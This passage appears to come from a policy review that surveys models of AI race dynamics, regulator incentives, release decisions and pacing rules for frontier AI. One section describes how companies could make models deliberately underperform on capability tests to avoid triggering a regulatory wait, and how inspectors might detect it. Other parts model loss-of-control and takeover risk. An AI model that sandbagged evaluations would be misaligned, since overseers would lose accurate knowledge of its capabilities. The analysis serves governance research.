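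The study compares two ways for a government to pay these regulators. A bounty pays only for catching an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour.

Suppose good tests cost 1, the payment is 1.2, and companies behave safely only when their regulator is good. Under the bounty, a good regulator catches nobody and loses 1, while a bad one breaks even. A larger bounty doesn't help, since good regulators still have nobody to catch. Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator keeps the payment and makes 0.2. A bad one has to return it and makes nothing, so a regulator does better by investing in good tests.

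Some regulators still become complacent. If companies are safe out of habit, whatever their regulator does, a bad regulator keeps the full 1.2. In the simulations, regulators then cut back and unsafe behaviour can return. The best detection rate for a high-quality regulator was about 60 per cent, because a higher rate also deterred risks that benefited the industry, though harm to the public would justify stricter detection.

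The weak point is the assumption that the government always discovers what a bad regulator missed. If it discovered only half of the misses, the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make good tests worthwhile. Failures may be easier to find after an accident, but waiting for one means a long detection delay.

### Journalists and users as informal regulators

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model AI development without a formal regulator. Users can adopt every AI product, adopt none, pay to follow a careful news source, or follow a free one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. The careful source judges a developer correctly with probability q.

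Safety pays for a developer if

share of users following the careful source × (2q − 1) × value of a customer > cost of safety

If the careful source is 90 per cent accurate, a customer is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.1, safety is profitable only if at least 31 per cent of users follow that source. At 60 per cent accuracy, safety would be unprofitable even if everyone followed the source.

Once most products are safe, however, users stop paying for careful news and adopt everything. Developers then cut corners until careful news becomes worth paying for again. The researchers also ran the model from more than a million starting points, and 38.6 per cent of the runs ended with only unsafe products and no users. In a version with random changes of strategy, populations could escape that state.

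The model assumes that a verdict on each developer is available before users choose, and that errors in these verdicts are random, but real news sources can share a bias for or against AI. The model also covers only harm to the user, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Users have less reason to pay for news about products that harm somebody else.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions between the same user and developer, and defines trust as checking less often. The model has three possible long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, and safe AI that many people use. The third requires that the penalty for unsafe AI exceed the cost of safety, and that checking be cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally. The model represents the regulator as a fixed penalty on every unsafe product in use, so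 it excludes the possibility that a regulator misses one or becomes complacent.

### Finding the right zone in time

A regulator that wants to punish unsafe behaviour only in the dilemma zone has to know the speed advantage and the setback risk. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that the data needed to estimate them are usually missing early in a technology's development. This is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma. Han offers voluntary agreements as an approach for when these data are missing.

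Under the race model, a regulator may be able to manage with less information. Suppose that a blanket rule makes all firms safe at no cost. With the values used above, firms then earn 50 at any level of risk. Without the rule, they earn 75 × (1 − p) wherever copying favours unsafe behaviour. Because these earnings fall linearly as risk rises, the blanket rule is better if the average risk, across the cases in which firms would be unsafe, is above 0.33. If every risk from 0 to 0.78 is equally likely, the average is 0.39, so the blanket rule is slightly better. Any harm to the public would strengthen the case for it. The model therefore supports selective sanctions only when the regulator can tell the zones apart fairly well or has good reason to think that the risk is low.

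A race may also pass through the dilemma zone while the regulator is studying it. Suppose the risk starts at 0.2 and doubles every six months as systems become more capable. The race enters the zone after about four months and leaves it after about twelve. A regulator that took a year to identify the zone would act just as firms were becoming cautious on their own.

Delay is a more basic problem for these models, because they count rounds instead of months and apply sanctions almost at once. Suppose a safe firm would need 36 months to win the prize. An unsafe rival with a speed of 1.5 would need 24. A sanction that cut the rival's speed to 0.5 would have to begin within 18 months for the safe firm to have a chance of winning. A government that needed 30 months to detect the problem and pass a rule would be six months too late to affect the race. Firms might hold back if they expected a sanction,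 but the players in these models copy past success instead of looking ahead. A newer contest model uses real units of time.

The idea that firms learn by copying is doubtful for an industry with only a few leading developers. Bova and colleagues admit that large companies may plan further ahead and imitate less, but they still consider the approach a useful first approximation.

The fixed list of strategies also limits how firms in the race models can resist a rule. A firm can be safe or unsafe, keep a promise or break it, and punish or reward a rival. It can't hide its actions, lobby for a weaker rule or redesign a product to fall outside the law. Alalawi and colleagues name relocation to a country with lighter rules as another missing option. The offset in these models therefore includes only the responses the modellers thought to list, whereas cigarette makers found new ways round each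 rule after it took effect.

The numbers are also mostly assumptions, although researchers have run an experiment with human players based on the race model. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list as a topic for future research how to model laws and AI technology that change together. They also want closer links between such models and experimental and real-world data.

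## The case that competing firms offset rules that leave speed free

In the race models above, unsafe firms go faster, but no firm chooses its speed directly. Other researchers let firms choose, and some conclude that safety rules will achieve less than intended while firms have that choice, because a laboratory that has to spend more on safety can also spend more on speed. On this view, a rule should limit the speed of all firms at once, as several proposed pacing laws would.

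The idea goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

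Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Otherwise the leader wins, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between teams. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to cut is therefore Δ/e. At that level, with a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent under full enmity and 60 per cent under half.

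Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger can grow with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about each other. Their model doesn't include the passage of time or a regulator, and each team chooses only once.

### A race measured in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a race of this kind in calendar time. (Gan is not the Gans who modelled learning from use.) The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

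A lab's computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab gives a share x to capability research, a share s to safety research and the rest to customers. Capability then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here φ(F) is how productive research is when models of capability F help with it, and it is ten times as high at the end as at the start. Speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a lab needs four times as much to go twice as fast. A lab that puts half its compute into research finishes in 18 months but takes about 15 to reach the halfway point. Halving that share delays the finish by only four months because the lab's compute keeps growing.

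The danger is a loss of control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet, is

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger from using a model of a given capability, which accumulates each month. The term with k is the danger from training a stronger model, which comes with each step up in capability, however long the step takes. S is safety knowledge, which grows by 0.086 a month when 5 per cent of compute goes to safety, so a year of safety research multiplies both dangers by 0.36. Slower progress therefore means more months of exposure to existing models, but also more safety knowledge before each new step. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

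### Why a lab refuses a month of delay

In the baseline, three labs race. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a basic value and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that. Arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning the prize, from one in three when all three are level to 55 per cent with a one-year lead over both rivals.

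Consider a lab that could finish a month later. The delay costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected value because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds get worse. In return the hazard falls, but the lab's own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only a third of what a month's delay by everyone would remove. It will accept the month only if a delay by everyone would reduce H by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. (Gan measures H in hundredths here, so 1 per cent means 0.01.)

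With N labs, the general condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where V is the reduction in H from one more month, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's odds change and the whole reduction in hazard counts. A month's delay is then worthwhile if V is at least r, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing lab needs V to be 33 times as high.

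| Situation | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
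| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

(The 37 months follow from the model's formula for arrival dates.)

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a pause. The labs can still finish because their compute grows almost 2,900-fold over the 69 months. By then safety knowledge has cut the hazard to 0.3 per cent of what it would otherwise be, compared with 21 per cent after 18 months. A government worried about foreign competitors might well refuse a delay of more than four years, and a common rule limited to one year achieves only about 40 per cent of the reduction.

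In the two rows where only one incentive changes, removing the reward for speed lowers risk by 63 of the 69 points that a common rule removes, and making each lab count all the hazard it adds lowers it by 42. These reductions sum to more than 69 because the incentives multiply. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times the weight to everything it gains from speed. A charge on research that covered the expected losses to rivals would make each lab count all its hazard while leaving it legally free to choose its own pace. The model therefore supports changing what a lab gains from speed, and a speed limit is just one way to do that.

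### How much of a safety rule the labs undo

In Gan's simulation, a government makes every lab devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, up from 5 per cent, and lets the lab decide how to use the rest. The labs then raise the share for research from 50 to 75 per cent, and risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

With research held at 50 per cent, the model's published equations give a risk of about 46 per cent. The rule's direct effect is then a reduction of 29 percentage points. The labs undo nearly 8 of those points, an offset of 26 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for a milder rule and for cases in which safety research becomes more productive.

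| Change | Research share after labs react | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk after labs react | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute on safety | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61.3% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| Safety research 50% more productive | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

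The labs speed up because a month of delay removes less hazard when safety is greater, while the prize is as attractive as before. They also speed up if safety research is less productive than assumed. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, research rises to 95 per cent and risk to 89 per cent, because a month of delay then yields too little knowledge to be worthwhile. The baseline happens to be near the point where waiting is most valuable.

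An offset of about a quarter is not large. It leaves three quarters of the rule's benefit, and the least dependent smokers in the cigarette study offset about as much. The stronger argument against relying on a safety rule alone is that the same 25 per cent safety share, combined with a common rule on speed, would bring risk down to 4.1 per cent. Most of the difference between that figure and the risk under the safety rule alone comes from racing that began before the rule, and only a little comes from the labs' reaction to it.

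The size of the reaction is also suspect. If 25 per cent of compute goes to safety and 75 per cent to research, nothing is left for customers. Labs in the model can do this because revenue from customers doesn't count towards their payoff. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably react less. But the model also leaves out that labs could easily get round the rule by labelling capability research as safety research. In the companion paper on allocating compute, Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart and that genuine safety work can advance capabilities too.

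### One lab that holds back

If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level set by the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A lab that cuts its research only to 10 per cent achieves a similar share, 30 per cent, of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

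The rivals' reaction reduces the risk here. If they had stayed at 50 per cent, risk would have been about 61 per cent, so the offset is negative. One lab's restraint achieves so little because the other two create two thirds of the hazard.

Gan finds that when one of three labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times a lab's basic value and speed up if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value, so the rivals don't react.

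Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about a single firm's restraint. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This depends heavily on the commitment being credible. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would collapse, because a lab that kept it would give up months worth 8.3 per cent to it for a reduction in hazard of 0.25 per cent.

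In both models, more competitors mean more danger. Gan gives each new lab its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a fixed pool of resources, and find that splitting it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds much the same for the United States and China, where a danger that both sides share cancels out of each side's decision about when to move.

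In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk once it arrives changes sign at the same critical number of firms. With only a few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because the firms have enough for both speed and safety. A limit on compute might then increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

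### The White House Accord

The AI industry's latest joint commitment is about safety and does not mention speed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: the chip maker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

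- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. There are no penalties, although the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

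Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could lower risk by making labs put more into safety, but the labs would then offset part of the gain. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each lab choose its own speed.

This follows almost directly from the model's assumption that an audit can change only safety effort. An auditor whose objections delayed a release by three months would be limiting speed, whatever it is called in the accord. Gan accepts that the model does not cover how well the monitoring works. Only two months of records exist, too few to show whether the board committees ever stop anything.

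A common rule would have legal problems of its own, since it is an agreement among competitors to hold back research. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Gan would treat standards for pacing research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

### The judgements behind the numbers

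The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model, not findings. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of companies and the group's guess that government caps on risk would reduce the 75 per cent to 40. Gan also chose the strength of the prize's pull so that racing labs would settle at a 50 per cent research share, so that figure is an input too. The model calculates how far results would move from that starting point under different rules.

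The productivity of safety research matters most, and Gan derives it from a guess that a 12-month pause would cut the hazard by 40 per cent. Gan concedes in an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. If it removed none, each month of delay would only add exposure, and even labs under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

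Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The prize also accounts for less of the gap between racing and coordination. Its share depends on whether the prize or the uncounted hazard is removed first, and the average over the two orders falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

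The calibration fails if the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, because labs would then put more than half of their compute into research even with no reward for speed. No prize could then reproduce the assumed share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but they did not cover a world already in a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher.

Short takeoffs cause a similar failure. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of prize makes 50 per cent research a stable choice, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. Gan shows that labs still race in these cases, even though the model cannot match the assumed research share. With the prize's strength kept at its baseline value, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 per cent of their compute into research, and risk is 77 to 79 per cent.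 A 36-month takeoff gives results close to the baseline.

The labs also choose one research share for the entire period, so they can't respond when a rival pulls ahead or breaks an agreement. This is probably the most important simplification, because a model that lets labs respond produces a rather different result.

### Firms that can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or avoid this risk by moving along the threshold.

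A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium.
- **Between that and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

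The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival races regardless. With one set of values from the paper (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.34, in units of current profit. Both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to pace alone.

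Voluntary restraint can therefore last in the middle range, because each firm knows that breaking away would set off a race. Labs in Gan's model have no means of retaliating in this way. The models also differ on whether better safety research speeds the race up or slows it down. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes racing labs go faster, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a faster-rising threshold favours pacing because firms that keep to it lose less growth.

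Restraint is harder to sustain if firms see a rival's model only when it comes out, because a firm can then build a hidden lead and keep it after its rival notices. In the example above, the paper's formula, applied to a constant hazard, implies that pacing lasts only if the lag before the rival notices is shorter than about 44 per cent of the time a pacing firm's profit takes to double. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing can last however long the lag is, and if the hazard is below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the lag is.

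Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the labs and report on models before release, as METR has done. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, but the teams they modeled could not use that knowledge to punish anyone. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, the White House Accord might also affect speed if auditors revealed each lab's internal progress to the others. The accord does not require the companies to publish the audits.

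### Openness and substitutes

Open source would go further than auditing. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, racing labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a limit on speed. No lab could get ahead, so hurrying would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each lab would take into account all the hazard it added.

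Actual releases differ greatly from this. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, and it can keep its best research private. Foreign rivals can read what it does publish. The model also counts only loss of control, so it leaves out the harm people might do with an AI system they can download.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes that harm when comparing ways to release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a developer withholds it, other people look for substitutes. They may steal the parameters, copy the model's behaviour through a paid service or use a foreign equivalent. Someone who finds substitutes at a rate λ per year has one by time t with probability

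1 − e^(−λt)

This is the offset to the decision to withhold, and it grows with time. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain public software. The offset is then 61 per cent for attackers and 50 per cent for defenders after one year, and 85 and 75 per cent after two. Withholding therefore holds defenders back for longer than the attackers it is aimed at. It works best against casual misusers, who have few other ways to get such a model.

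The developer might give selected defenders an early copy, but this protects people only if the defenders put it to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need five months on average, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If they need two years and attackers need three months, the same head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

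With the baseline values, giving defenders an early copy before public release ranks slightly above immediate release with safeguards. But every value is an assumption, and the ranking is sensitive to them. Across 2,048 combinations of values, release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. When Commey narrowed or widened the input ranges, the share of combinations in which keeping control was best varied between 8 and 32 per cent.

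Keeping control of a model did best where casual misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes. Developers may therefore need to treat two equally capable models differently, depending on what else is available and how quickly defenders can act. A capability threshold alone is not enough to decide whether a developer should withhold a model.

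## The case for rules that act before harm or adjust automatically

In Commey's comparison, the developer chooses when to release a model, and a government can only react to the result. Some people argue that if regulators are always late and firms always adapt, reacting more forcefully will keep disappointing, so a law should change the feedback loop itself. It can require a check before any harm occurs, or set in advance what will happen when a measurement crosses a threshold.

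In *Places to Intervene in a System* (1999), the systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of change by effectiveness, from 1 (strongest) to 12 (weakest). The table lists the ones that matter most here, with examples from AI regulation.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Constants and parameters | The size of a fine |
| 9 | The length of delays, relative to how fast the system changes | The months an authority takes to write a rule |
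| 8 | The strength of balancing loops | The number of inspectors |
| 7 | The strength of reinforcing loops | How much each AI model speeds up work on the next |
| 6 | The structure of information flows | Whether outsiders learn about a model before its release |
| 5 | The rules of the system | Whether a developer needs permission first |

A higher fine leaves a firm with the same goal and the same ways of reaching it, so the firm adapts much as it did to the lower one. New information can create a feedback loop that did not exist before, and usually costs less than rebuilding anything. Changing the rules changes what firms can do. Meadows also thought that slowing a reinforcing loop is generally better than speeding up the balancing loop that opposes it. This fits the earlier result that a regulator can tolerate a longer delay when growth is slower.

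The ranking rests on judgement rather than measurement, and a change near the top of the list can still fail. Australia changed a rule when it banned the words "light" and "mild" on cigarettes, but manufacturers switched to other words. A design's details matter more than its rank, especially which delay it shortens and how firms can respond.

### Approval before release

An approval law requires a developer to show that a model is safe enough before the public can use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such approvals, tied to the amount of computing power involved. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor each country's system. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

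The authority may take as long to decide as it would after an accident, but harm no longer accumulates in the meantime. The delay instead affects the developer and its customers, who lose the benefits of a safe model while the authority examines it.

Even an unreliable check can prevent a lot of harm. The product in the earlier example causes about 5,450 incidents in the three years before a rule stops it. If reviewers caught half of such products before release, the average would fall to about 2,725 incidents per product. A government that acted only after harm occurred would have to act about six months sooner to achieve the same reduction.

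Requiring approval before release stops developers from releasing a product quickly and fighting the rule later, when many customers depend on it. But it also gives them a reason to keep their best models in-house, where the requirement doesn't apply and the models can still help build their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes letting the government block dangerous training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but expects disputes over it, because the science of risk assessment is not good enough to settle them.

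Firms can also divide a system into parts that don't need approval. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes how a company might replace one high-risk system with a filter, a recommendation tool and human reviewers, none of which counts as high-risk alone. Suppose an audit of hiring software rejects any component that selects women at less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. Three components used in sequence, each selecting women at 90 per cent of the men's rate, would all pass, but together they would select women at 73 per cent of the men's rate.

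### Triggers fixed in advance

A legislature can decide in advance that a duty will begin when a measured capability or incident rate reaches a certain level. Most of the delay in deciding then occurs before the danger arises. Firms find it harder to lobby against the duty in a crisis, and the written threshold doesn't rise as officials get used to incidents. Regulators still have to wait for the measurement to show that the threshold has been reached.

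*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed example. A family of models becomes subject to a waiting period as soon as any version, even a partly trained one, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer files a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days may use that version only for safety testing. It may keep training the version during that time, because banning further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

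The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies could respond by making their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability, which would lower the measurement. It suggests that inspectors could probably catch this by training a model further on such tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it.

Incident counts are easier to distort, because serious incidents are rare and authorities often depend on firms to report them. Suppose a duty begins after any year with at least three reported serious incidents. With full reporting, a true rate of one incident a year gives an 8 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, and a true rate of three gives a 58 per cent chance that the count reaches three. If the threat of the duty led firms to report only half of their incidents, the 58 per cent chance would fall to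 19 per cent.

A trigger also has to stay in place until something sets it off. Anthropic had a voluntary one in its responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described it as a promise to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Anthropic later weakened that promise, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

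In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development across companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The trigger would be AI systems improving themselves faster than society can manage the consequences. Without a numerical threshold, someone would still have to decide during the emergency whether this was happening, which would bring back much of the decision delay.

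*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) examines how an automatic rule affected engineering students at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina. Students who complete too few courses lose their "regular" status, and with it their full enrolment privileges. The paper used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of this rule from the effect of poor results. It found that losing regular status raised the risk of dropping out by more than the students' performance could explain. Students who fell behind lost access to courses, which put them further behind. Students also planned their course loads around keeping the status.

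Paz reports the direction of the effect but not its size, and the data come from a single university. Still, the rule acted promptly and added to the problem it was measuring. A trigger for AI could do the same if it kept a developer's newest model away from the people trying to make it safe. The exemption for safety testing in annawang's design avoids this.

### Thresholds that an agency can change

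A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training runs grow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if a legislature set a threshold equal to the largest training run of the day, the largest run three years later would be 35 times that size. With Epoch AI's newer doubling time of 5.2 months, it would be 121 times that size, and the law would cover many models far behind the frontier.

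The same threshold can also be too high, because better algorithms need less computing power to reach a given capability. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 such improvements in two language models and doubts that caps on compute alone would slow algorithmic progress much.

A legislature could make the threshold rise automatically. If the threshold doubled every seven months and training compute doubled every 5.2 months, the largest run after three years would be only 3.4 times the threshold. But a formula can't account for a new technique, so some proposals leave the adjustment to an agency. Amodei would let an agency lengthen a waiting period substantially, and the AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust its limits on computing power accordingly.

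Whenever the number has to change, an agency can decide faster than a legislature. In the earlier model of a gap that does not grow by itself, an agency with three-month-old figures could correct 12 per cent of the gap each month without overshooting, compared with only 1 per cent for a legislature with a three-year delay.

Frequent changes also give firms less reason to design a model that falls just below the threshold, which may move before the model is ready. Firms would probably lobby the agency instead, and they could do so with less public attention than in a legislature. If the agency could lengthen a wait but not shorten it, firms would have no reason to lobby it for a shorter one, although they would still fight each increase.

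### A limit on pace

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing capability growth so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

The November essay proposed requiring developers to wait after training a much more capable model, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

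The wait does not make a regulator any faster. It gives evaluators time to test a model before that model affects the next one, and it slows the reinforcing loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The following calculation gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that capability, C, grows in proportion to the capability of the best model a developer may use for research, which is the best one from W months ago:

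dC/dt = a·C(t − W)

Here a is the growth rate without a wait. With a wait, the growth rate λ satisfies λ = a·e^(−λW), which gives these doubling times:

| Wait | Slow loop | Fast loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1 month |
| 14 days | 6.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 2 months | 7.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 3 months | 7.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 months | 10.7 months | 4.3 months |

A three-month wait slows the slow loop by less than a quarter and the fast one by more than half. In the slow loop, it would raise the longest delay a regulator could have from 8.7 to 11.3 months, which would still not help a government that needed three years. The real effect would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that all progress depends on help from AI, and human researchers don't have to wait.

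More detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI research. Lifland calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation, so its figures are not independent confirmation. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because developers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

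Developers could shorten the delay further by improving their models in steps too small to start a wait. Lifland's estimate generously assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14 days grossly inadequate. Even if six generations of models were each delayed by the full 14 days, the total would be only 84 days.

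These effects are all small compared with the uncertainty about when the milestones would arrive without a wait. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model and varied how quickly AI improves at judging whether research has real value. Changing that one assumption moved the projected date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

### Stronger limits and how firms might evade them

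The AI Futures Project had published its own proposal in August 2026, after about a week's work. It has four options:

- **A temporary pause:** developers could, for example, have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute:** developers would use at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
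- **A nine-month lag:** only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.
- **A limit on risk:** outside assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 per cent a month.

Much of the proposal deals with evasion. A developer that had to reserve compute for customers could get an outside company to generate training data with its models and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Developers would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. This would discourage them from passing off capability research as safety research, because their rivals would benefit from it too. However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety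 experiments to avoid revealing them.

A fixed share of compute adds time mostly while AI is still relatively weak, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is least valuable. A lag has more effect later, as in the fast loop above.

The limit on risk is closest to what a regulator wants, but a monthly limit does not cap the total. If three companies each used their full 1 per cent a month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40 per cent after 17 months and 66 per cent after three years. Companies could lower the monthly risk and still increase the total by taking longer. They would also constantly press assessors to find their models safe.

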